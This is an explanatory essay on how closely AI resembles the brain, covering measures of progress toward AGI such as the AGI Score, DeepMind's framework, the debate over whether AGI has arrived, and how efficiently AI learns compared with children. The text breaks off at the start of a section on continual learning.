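# How Close AI Has Come to Brain-Like Intelligence, and What Slow Progress Says About the Near Future

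## What "brain-like" can mean, and the argument from slow progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Its founders took some of their ideas from the brain, and people have judged AI systems against the brain ever since. Some people argue that AI still works nothing like a brain after about seventy years of research. They conclude that large advances are not near and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, must be a long way off.

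Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on what "like a brain" means, and defining that takes some knowledge of how brains and AI systems work.

### Where the comparison came from

In 1943, before the field was called artificial intelligence, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts set out to describe the nervous system mathematically. They treated each brain cell, or neuron, as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of these devices could carry out simple calculations on true and false statements. Their work led to the artificial neural network, a program in which many simple connected units pass numbers to one another and training sets the strength of each connection. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's model "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous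 systems, because no nervous system is wired that way.

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, the start of the seventy years. Two years later the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine by the computer scientist Frank Rosenblatt that read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would fall on the left or the right. It was new because it learned. The psychologist Donald Hebb had pointed out in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Rosenblatt gave each connection an adjustable number, called a weight, which changed according to whether the machine's predictions were right.

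Computers of the time were too weak to take the idea much further, and money was short. Many researchers wrote explicit instructions instead. In a survey of neuroscience and AI, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe this symbolic approach as manipulating logical symbols, with rules of thumb to shorten the search for a solution. For much of the seventy years, then, few people in AI were trying to build anything like a brain, so the record from that period is weak evidence about how fast a sustained attempt would go.

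### Neurons, units and weights

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. A neuron receives molecules called neurotransmitters on its branches, the dendrites. Some of these molecules excite the cell and others inhibit it. When excitation outweighs inhibition, a burst of electricity runs down the cell's long fibre, the axon, and releases neurotransmitters towards the next cells. The junction between two cells is called a synapse, and the brain learns in large part by changing the strength of its synapses.

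Neurons do much more than switch on and off. Cobb gives the example of a cell in a maggot that fires when the animal's body stretches too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the body stretches. Molecules called neuromodulators also spread widely through the brain and let it adapt to a new situation over seconds or minutes.

An artificial unit is far simpler. It multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

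$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here $b$ is another adjustable number. In the perceptron, $f$ gave 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Modern networks mostly use functions whose output varies gradually, and they stack units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Matching the complexity of a single biological neuron takes five to eight such layers, according to Quanta Magazine.

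Training is the search for good weights. Take one unit with a single input, whose output is $wx$. Suppose the input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the right answer is 3. The output is 1, so the squared error is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is $2(1-3)\times 2 = -8$, so a larger weight would give a smaller error. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from the weight raises it to 1.3. The output rises to 2.6 and the squared error drops to 0.16. A training run repeats this step an enormous number of times, on all the weights at once.

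In a network with many layers, it is hard to tell how much a weight in an early layer contributed to an error in the output. Backpropagation solves this problem with the chain rule, computing the slopes for the last layer, using them to compute the slopes for the layer before it, and working back to the input. Quanta Magazine credits the method to the computer scientist Paul Werbos in the 1980s and notes an influential 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues. The idea did not come directly from neuroscience. Networks reached three layers in the 1990s and grew to dozens and then hundreds only in the 2010s, with faster parallel computing.

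### How a large language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Most LLMs use a design called the transformer. The system splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the tokens before it, scores their relevance, and mixes their numbers in proportion to the scores. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

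*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), a theoretical paper from a neurotechnology company, describes the usual training of a model in three steps. Developers pre-train the model on a vast amount of data, fine-tune it on selected examples of the intended use, and then adjust it using human ratings of its answers.

The weights of a standard LLM stay fixed after training. If a user pastes in a manual, the model can draw on it for the rest of the conversation because the attention scores depend on whatever text is present, but the model retains nothing from it once the text is gone. Reading the same manual would slightly change a person's brain. In *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, Musser (2024) lists this lack of open-ended learning among the weaknesses of LLMs.

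Writers disagree about how brain-like the transformer is. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as notably unlike brains because they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues say that attention mirrors processes in the cortex. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because The Transmitter contrasts mechanisms while the survey mostly compares roles, such as working memory.

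### Four senses of likeness

*Likeness of ability* means that an AI can do what people can do, by whatever means. A traditional chess program has this likeness, but only in chess. It beats the best human players by searching far more positions than a person could examine, yet it has no parts that resemble neurons and does not improve by playing.

Ability in this sense is different from imitation. A machine that multiplies faster than any person has the ability, but a judge could immediately tell it from a human. Conversely, *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) suggests that a system that makes human-like errors, and is unsure where people are unsure, may count as human-like even if it is less accurate overall.

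*Likeness of learning* means that an AI acquires skills as people do, from little experience and throughout its life. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, shows that an AI can become highly skilled without learning this way. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post by Yarrow on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the figures. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 games between humans, which is about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach Grandmaster level, which is more than a thousand times as much practice as any human professional has had.

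*Likeness of processing* means that an AI's internal activity resembles that of the brain on the same input. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) explains why behaviour alone cannot establish it. A system's behaviour is $g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns an input into an internal state and $g$ turns that state into an action. Two systems that act differently must differ somewhere inside, but two that act alike may still have little in common internally. For example, two pupils can both write down 102 for 17 times 6, one by repeated addition and the other from memory.

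Networks can also come to process information somewhat as brains do without being designed to. Researchers have compared image-recognition networks with recordings from monkey brains, working out the relation between the two on part of the data and testing it on the rest. An article in The Transmitter reports that networks and brains responded similarly to the same pictures, although the networks had been trained only to label them correctly. Some of the resemblance comes from the layered design of many image networks, which goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, where successive layers of neurons respond to increasingly complex details. But this design copies the cortex only very loosely and includes none of its cell types or chemistry.

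*Likeness of structure* means that an AI copies the brain's cells, wiring or learning rules. Spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, resemble the brain's structure more closely than ordinary networks do. But Feather and colleagues note that spiking networks are often worse at predicting both brain activity and behaviour. They also cite cases where a biologically inspired component made a model behave more like people or predict neural responses better. Copying structure therefore sometimes makes an AI more brain-like in other ways, but doesn't guarantee it. A maggot, for example, has real neurons and learns from its surroundings all its life, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

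Donoso uses two categories instead of the four listed above. Functional AGI would do what a human brain does on many kinds of task, as well as a well-informed person. Structural AGI would involve replicating the brain's structure "or discovering equivalent architectures", so that a system could acquire its own knowledge and develop its abilities up to the human level. Functional AGI roughly corresponds to likeness of ability, while structural AGI combines likeness of structure and learning. But because equivalent architectures also count, a machine could qualify by teaching itself as a child does, without copying any feature of brain tissue. Neither category separately covers likeness of processing, which is a little odd because the paper proposes training models on recordings of brain activity. Donoso thinks functional AGI is the easier goal, but that present models still fall short of it.

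### The argument, step by step

With the senses apart, the argument from slow progress looks like this:

1. In about seventy years, AI has moved only a little way toward brain-like intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires brain-likeness.
3. The pace will not change much.
4. So large advances are not near.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, published a well-known related argument in 2011. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, describes it in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed science of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three unlikely by 2045. He argued that brain science advances irregularly and that the more researchers understand, the more complicated the next level becomes,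 an obstacle that also slows AI. His case rests on the pace of progress rather than on premise 2, since he allowed for a machine built from scratch. AI Impacts found too little support for his argument about pace. Without comparable measures of progress, a reader cannot tell whether "slow" and "far to go" rule out arrival by a given date. Irregular progress also makes an early arrival harder to rule out, because a large advance could come soon.

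The economist Robin Hanson put a number on premise 1 in *AI Progress Estimate*. He guessed that over twenty years the part of AI he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that human-level AI is probably at least a century away.

Yarrow reaches a sceptical view by a different route. In the post, Yarrow lists six unsolved problems (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability), claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them, and calls AGI very unlikely within five to ten years. But Yarrow rejects premise 3 as a basis for prediction. Someone impressed by AI's general progress could extrapolate and expect it to continue, while someone who looks only at the six problems could extrapolate and expect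 to wait centuries. Yarrow considers both extrapolations worthless without a theory of what drives the trend. The claim that LLMs have made no progress on these problems is by far the boldest in the post, and measurements can test it.

Premises 1 and 2 of the numbered argument must use "brain-like" in the same sense, but a sense that makes one easier to defend tends to weaken the other. If it means structure, premise 1 is easy to defend, but premise 2 becomes a contested claim about engineering, which people dispute by pointing out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. If it means ability, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 is harder to defend because programs already beat world champions at Go and predict the structure of almost any known protein. The sceptic's best option is probably to use "brain-like" to mean learning as people do. LLMs do learn differently from people,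 and it is at least plausible that a mind unable to learn on the job could not match people in every area.

Each step needs different evidence. To test premise 1, researchers can score AI against human mental abilities, compare how much experience people and machines need to learn the same thing, and compare activity inside models with activity inside brains. Premise 3 needs measurements repeated over the years to show how fast any gap is closing. Premise 2 depends on what systems with little resemblance to a brain can already do, and on whether they fail because they lack something brains have. Neuroscientists disagree about this premise. In Quanta Magazine, Srikanth Ramaswamy expects biological detail to play a huge role in enabling networks to reason, while Thomas Naselaris sees AI as a search for "new routes to intelligence". The inference to the conclusion depends on probability, because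 a slow record counts against early AGI only to the extent that such a record would be less likely if AGI were near.

### No AGI soon, or no useful advances soon

"Large advances are not near" can mean that no AI will soon match people in all areas, or that AI will not soon become much more useful. People often confuse the two, but the premises support only the first forecast, about AGI, because premise 2 concerns only general intelligence. The second would also require the premise that useful machines must be generally intelligent. That premise is false, because the protein programs are useful without being generally intelligent.

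In *AI versus the human brain*, Stone (2024) divides AI researchers in much the same way. Those he calls scientists want to build a machine that could think like a human, while technologists want to solve a difficult problem and do not mind how. Technologists can therefore make great progress in a decade when scientists make none.

The forecast of much greater usefulness can still fail if LLMs remain unreliable. In a 2023 interview quoted in Yarrow's post, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that if LLMs disappointed economically, which he thought unlikely, he would blame their reliability, because much of their value is lost if people still have to check every result. Yarrow adds that some work requires 99.999% accuracy, and 90% is no use. Such reliability has little to do with resemblance to a brain. A model with frozen weights might be reliable enough for bookkeeping while being nowhere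 near AGI, and a machine that learned as flexibly as a child might be far too erratic for the same work.

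## Scoring AI against human mental abilities

Similarity of ability is probably the easiest of the four senses to measure, because psychologists have spent more than a century building tests of what people can do. A tester can give a machine much the same tasks without knowing how it works. The results are hard to interpret, however, when a machine does excellently on some tests and scores zero on others.

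### The AGI Score

The most detailed attempt with published results is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up using factor analysis. This statistical method searches many people's scores on many tests for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it.

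Hendrycks and colleagues picked ten broad abilities, adapted tasks from human test batteries, and made each ability worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows how many points they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), for each ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
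| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
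| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The marks within each ability explain some odd-looking rows. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, but only half marks for finding hidden rules in examples. It got no marks for adaptation, which involves working out a card-sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". In memory retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding hallucination (stating made-up facts). In speed, both got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and zero for the other seven tasks, many of which need sight, hearing or control of a mouse.

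Hendrycks and colleagues describe the AGI Score's tasks instead of setting a fixed exam, and they leave the grading to human judgement, so two careful graders could reach different totals. They also award only whole points. A gap of two or three points between models would therefore mean very little, but the thirty-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is too large to be explained by differences in grading. The score covers thinking but not physical skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

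These results make it hard to claim that AI has moved only a little way toward human ability. The narrower claim that AI has made little progress in learning has more support, because the only ability on which both models scored zero is long-term memory storage, which means retaining new facts, stories and procedures from recent experience. Models with frozen weights can't do this. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the usual workarounds, which are to use a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in place of memory and a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. They argue that relying on a long context window takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

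### Newer models

GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, but there appears to be no published AGI Score for any model from 2026. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The best available substitute is separate evidence on each weak area.

Several of these were already improving when the score came out. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines them using separate benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Khoja is also a co-author of the AGI Score. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, still below the human average. The best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible.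 Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close all the gaps except memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, if run inside software that managed its work, would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but he doubted it would reach 100%. He listed things that AI still did worse than almost all people, including managing projects longer than a couple of days and judging how sure to be of an answer. Newer models have since appeared, so some of his list may be out of date.

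The latest model in this debate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. The consultancy Forrester thinks Astra has only just crossed the firm's threshold for a system that teaches itself. According to its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Astra learned during a set of unfamiliar puzzles with the help of special memory software from OpenAI, but "the learning dies with the run". The AGI Score's storage tasks, worth ten points, require a model to recall things from yesterday or last weekend. Learning that disappears at the end of a session would earn few of those points, perhaps none, and a model that earns none can't score above 90% overall.

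### How to average an uneven profile

GPT-5's total of 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten scores, which are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent of full marks. Averaging lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a perfect score in mathematics offsets a zero in memory storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that differ in how harshly they treat unevenness:

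$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores, and $p$ controls how much low scores pull down the average. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the scores' product. With $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For a system that scores 80 on one ability and 20 on another, the three averages are 50, 40 and 32. If both scores were 50, all three would be 50.

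The geometric mean multiplies scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its mean zero. GPT-4's mean is also zero, so this measure misses the progress between the two models. Fourati instead varies $p$ from $-1$ to $1$ and averages the results. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. GPT-5 is still far ahead, but it is about a quarter of the way to 100% instead of more than half.

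Some of Fourati's intermediate figures should be read with caution. He gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, a point above the published total, and a geometric mean of 16%, although the true geometric mean is zero because some of the scores are zero. He gets 16% by replacing those zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number he uses. With the published scores, a billionth of full marks gives 8%, a millionth gives about 15%, and a thousandth gives 31%. The final figure of 24% is much less sensitive to this choice, and falls only to about 22% if the zeros are left in.

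Strict averages also react strongly to small changes near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 1% of full marks, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point and its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39%, though users would notice little difference. Scores also depend on how testers divide up the abilities. GPT-5's 60% on auditory processing fell almost to zero when Fourati applied the geometric mean within that category, because the model got no marks for musical judgement or for rhythm, which many intelligent people also lack.

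Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the job. A model that retains nothing from one day to the next can still prove a theorem in an afternoon, but it would make a poor project manager. No single average can reflect its suitability for both jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be "functionally impaired" by a form of amnesia.

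### Weights, leaked questions and borrowed tests

The equal weights are a choice too, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, and the other seven abilities shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 68%. If the three memory abilities made up half instead, it would score 48%. The claim that AI is "57% of the way to AGI" therefore depends partly on the decision to count speed as much as reasoning.

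The percentage also doesn't measure how much work remains. Gaining the points for musical judgement might take a few months, while gaining the points for memory storage might require an idea nobody has had yet.

Contamination can inflate scores, because a model that saw the questions and answers during training may only be remembering them. Some companies also train on material very close to the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions, or using similar but distinct ones, to see whether performance holds up. This works better for arithmetic, where new problems are easy to write, than for reasoning, where testers have to invent a kind of puzzle that doesn't resemble anything on the internet.

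A deeper problem is that these tests were designed for people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can infer many abilities from a few results. Someone who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly remember a shopping list until the evening, so there is little need to check. GPT-5, however, gets full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage. A high mark on one test is therefore weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person, and a tester has to check each ability separately.

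The bundling affects which abilities are on the list. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree, however important it is. A machine could lack such an ability and still do well on every test in the battery.

A test can also measure something different in a machine than it does in a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. Much of those models' apparent weakness in reasoning was difficulty interpreting images.

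### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a procedure that would deal with several of these problems. It also lists ten abilities, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as realising that an answer may be wrong. Executive functions include planning and holding back an impulsive response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The list covers what a system can do, not how it does it, so scoring a system against it shows only how similar its abilities are to a person's.

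Testing has three stages. Testers first give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private so that they don't end up in the AI's training data, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each faculty and draw a profile from the ten results.

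A percentile improves on the AGI Score especially because it comes from people who actually sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues define full marks on the AGI Score by judgement, and say that 100% stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than most graduates have done.

Percentiles can still mislead, because most people aren't above the median on everything. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard, the same as the chance of ten heads in a row. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but probably still a small minority. An AI could therefore miss this standard and yet be as capable overall as many people in the sample.

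Testers also have to decide what counts as the AI. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date online has shown only that it can search. Astra's memory software raises the same problem, because the system's memory score would depend on whether the software counts as part of the AI or as an outside aid, like a notebook.

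The paper proposes a framework but does not yet report results for any real system, and its example profiles describe hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which are areas a sceptic would most want to examine.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

While some researchers were working out how to measure the distance to AGI, four others argued in a Nature commentary in early 2026 that current LLMs already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who wrote the commentary, work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

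Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and his colleagues judge general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. No person is perfect or can do every mental task, so they don't require that of a machine. Nor must it think as humans do or outperform them. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation of the kind Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad. Chen and his colleagues hold that the best LLMs meet both. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery,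 which few people achieve.

Their appeal to fairness is persuasive. If a person who can't drive or do algebra still counts as generally intelligent, it seems unreasonable to demand every ability from a machine. But this argument excuses only gaps that ordinary people have. Almost every adult can remember today what a colleague explained yesterday, and someone who couldn't would need care. David Duffy, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, compares LLMs to patients with neurological deficits and doesn't think the deficits rule out general intelligence. He may well be right about intelligence, but it is harder to see how a system with amnesia matches people across the range of cognitive tasks.

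Much of the disagreement comes from using those two different standards. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that the commentary starts from a demanding definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It later dismisses the objection that some of those tasks involve a body as biased toward humans, even though its own definition was about humans. The case that AGI has arrived is fairly good if the standard is "sufficient breadth and depth", but the AGI Score's zeros count heavily against it if the standard is "almost all cognitive tasks".

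Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several families of AGI definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition that counts task performance. It failed under definitions based on human test batteries, on efficiency in learning new skills, or on Google DeepMind's earlier levels of AGI, and the evidence was inconclusive under economic definitions. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the result is more a careful opinion than a measurement, but it shows that people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

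Other critics reject the commentary's evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores don't establish flexibility in unfamiliar situations. They cite a comparison in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This evidence is useful because a count of correct answers would miss the difference. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is less persuasive, because a small effect could reflect firms' slowness to adopt AI rather than limits in what it can do.

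The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He imagines an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test without understanding anything. We infer intelligence from another person's conversation partly because we know that the person has a brain like ours, and we don't know this about an LLM. His argument is logically sound, but the example does little to show what LLMs are. Unlike a stored table of known replies, they can answer questions that appear nowhere in their training data. Going further would require examining what happens inside the models, which is a question of how closely their processing resembles the brain's.

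Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to treat intelligent-seeming language from LLMs as evidence of intelligence, because engineers designed them to produce it. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, where the whole task is to seem human. It applies much less to a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and Salvaggio acknowledges that code either runs or doesn't.

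One reply in the commentary is relevant to premise 2, the claim that general intelligence has to be brain-like. Chen and his colleagues answer the objection that LLMs need far more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill already acquired. But a master who learned slowly can still pick up a new opening next week and remember it, and an LLM whose weights no longer change can't do the equivalent.

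*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, mainly criticizes the question of whether machines have human-level intelligence. If such intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there may be no single thing for a machine to have or lack. This view fits the test results better than a plain yes or no.

### Whether the standard moves

People who think AI has already met the standard often accuse sceptics of changing it. This pattern is called the AI effect: once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" and offer their score as a fixed standard. Sceptics usually reply that the earlier tests were poor, and that people found this out when a machine passed them.

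Both explanations can be true, but they predict different things. If an old test was poor, some systems should pass it while plainly lacking general ability. Chess programs did this, and people learned from them that chess doesn't need general intelligence. The Turing test has the same problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges. The look-up table objection is also much older than LLMs, so critics didn't invent it when GPT-4.5 succeeded.

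Old definitions of AGI are another check, since nobody wrote them to exclude today's models. Burnell and colleagues quote two. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, described systems that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in almost any operation needing human intelligence. A 2007 book that helped establish the term described systems that could learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. Both definitions include learning, so a sceptic in 2026 who objects that models don't retain what they learn in use isn't adding a new requirement.

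The charge is fairer against some other demands. Chen and his colleagues complain that industry leaders ask AI for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That would be a poor test of mental ability because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has also earned billions.

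The standard for AGI can also be lowered. As early as 2023, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) responded to two prominent researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had declared that AGI was here. GPT-4, from the same year, later scored 27%. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the Nature commentary of weakening the definition in the same way. Forrester was consistent in declaring AGI, since it applied a definition it had published 13 months earlier, but its requirements are rather modest. For collaboration, for instance, a system only has to clarify a user's goals through conversation.

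Fixing a test in advance makes it easier to check whether critics are moving the goalposts. In October 2025 Khoja put the chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. If that happens and critics only then object to the choice of the ten abilities, they will find it hard to defend themselves against that charge. Todd has already said that even 100% probably wouldn't be enough, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark. He doesn't say which abilities those are, so it is unclear what result would change his mind.

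## Comparing how efficiently AI and people learn

A person can learn a new card game in an evening and still know how to play it a month later. Sceptics doubt that today's AI can do anything quite like this. They say that AI systems need far too much practice, stop learning once developers release them, get their information about the physical world mainly from descriptions, and use too much energy. On this view, a system that has many skills but can't readily learn new ones isn't generally intelligent.

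The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence") argues that general intelligence requires fast learning and that current systems learn extremely slowly. It therefore puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 150,000 times as many. The ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of that text taught the models things no ten-year-old knows, such as case law and dozens of programming languages. But even a thousandth of it would be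 far more than any child hears.

The essay makes a similar comparison for AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. Even someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would get only 23 years of practice. AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years, more than 2,500 times as much.

According to the essay, developers can't always make up for slow learning with more data, because for many skills the data doesn't exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions are available, for privacy reasons, and few people film confidential negotiations or the use of obscure factory tools. The missing data matters less if a model can apply what it learned elsewhere, as a new therapist does. The essay argues that LLMs can barely do this, and says that after trillions of words of output, they had not produced a single correct and new idea in any academic field.

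This last point no longer holds. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the non-profit behind a well-known series of AI puzzle tests, cites a new result in quantum physics that an automated system based on a reasoning model found in late 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin counted a mathematical breakthrough by an OpenAI model among the year's main evidence about AGI. A model can evidently learn inefficiently and still go beyond its training data.

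A common objection to comparing AI with children is that children have a head start. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network starts from random weights, so its training has to provide what children inherit as well as what they learn. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared the first stage of LLM training to a crude form of evolution.

The reply is reasonable but explains only part of the gap. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of times as much. Genes can therefore pass on a rough plan of the brain and some rules for learning, but not a large store of facts, and people did not evolve to play StarCraft. Evolution seems mostly to have given people the ability to learn quickly, which is what the sceptics say AI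 lacks.

However, adults don't learn from scratch either. After being told once that a "blicket" is a spoon with a hole in it, an LLM can use the word correctly in its next sentence. The ratio of 150,000 measures only how much experience a model needs to become competent in the first place, not how much it needs to learn one more thing.

### Continual learning

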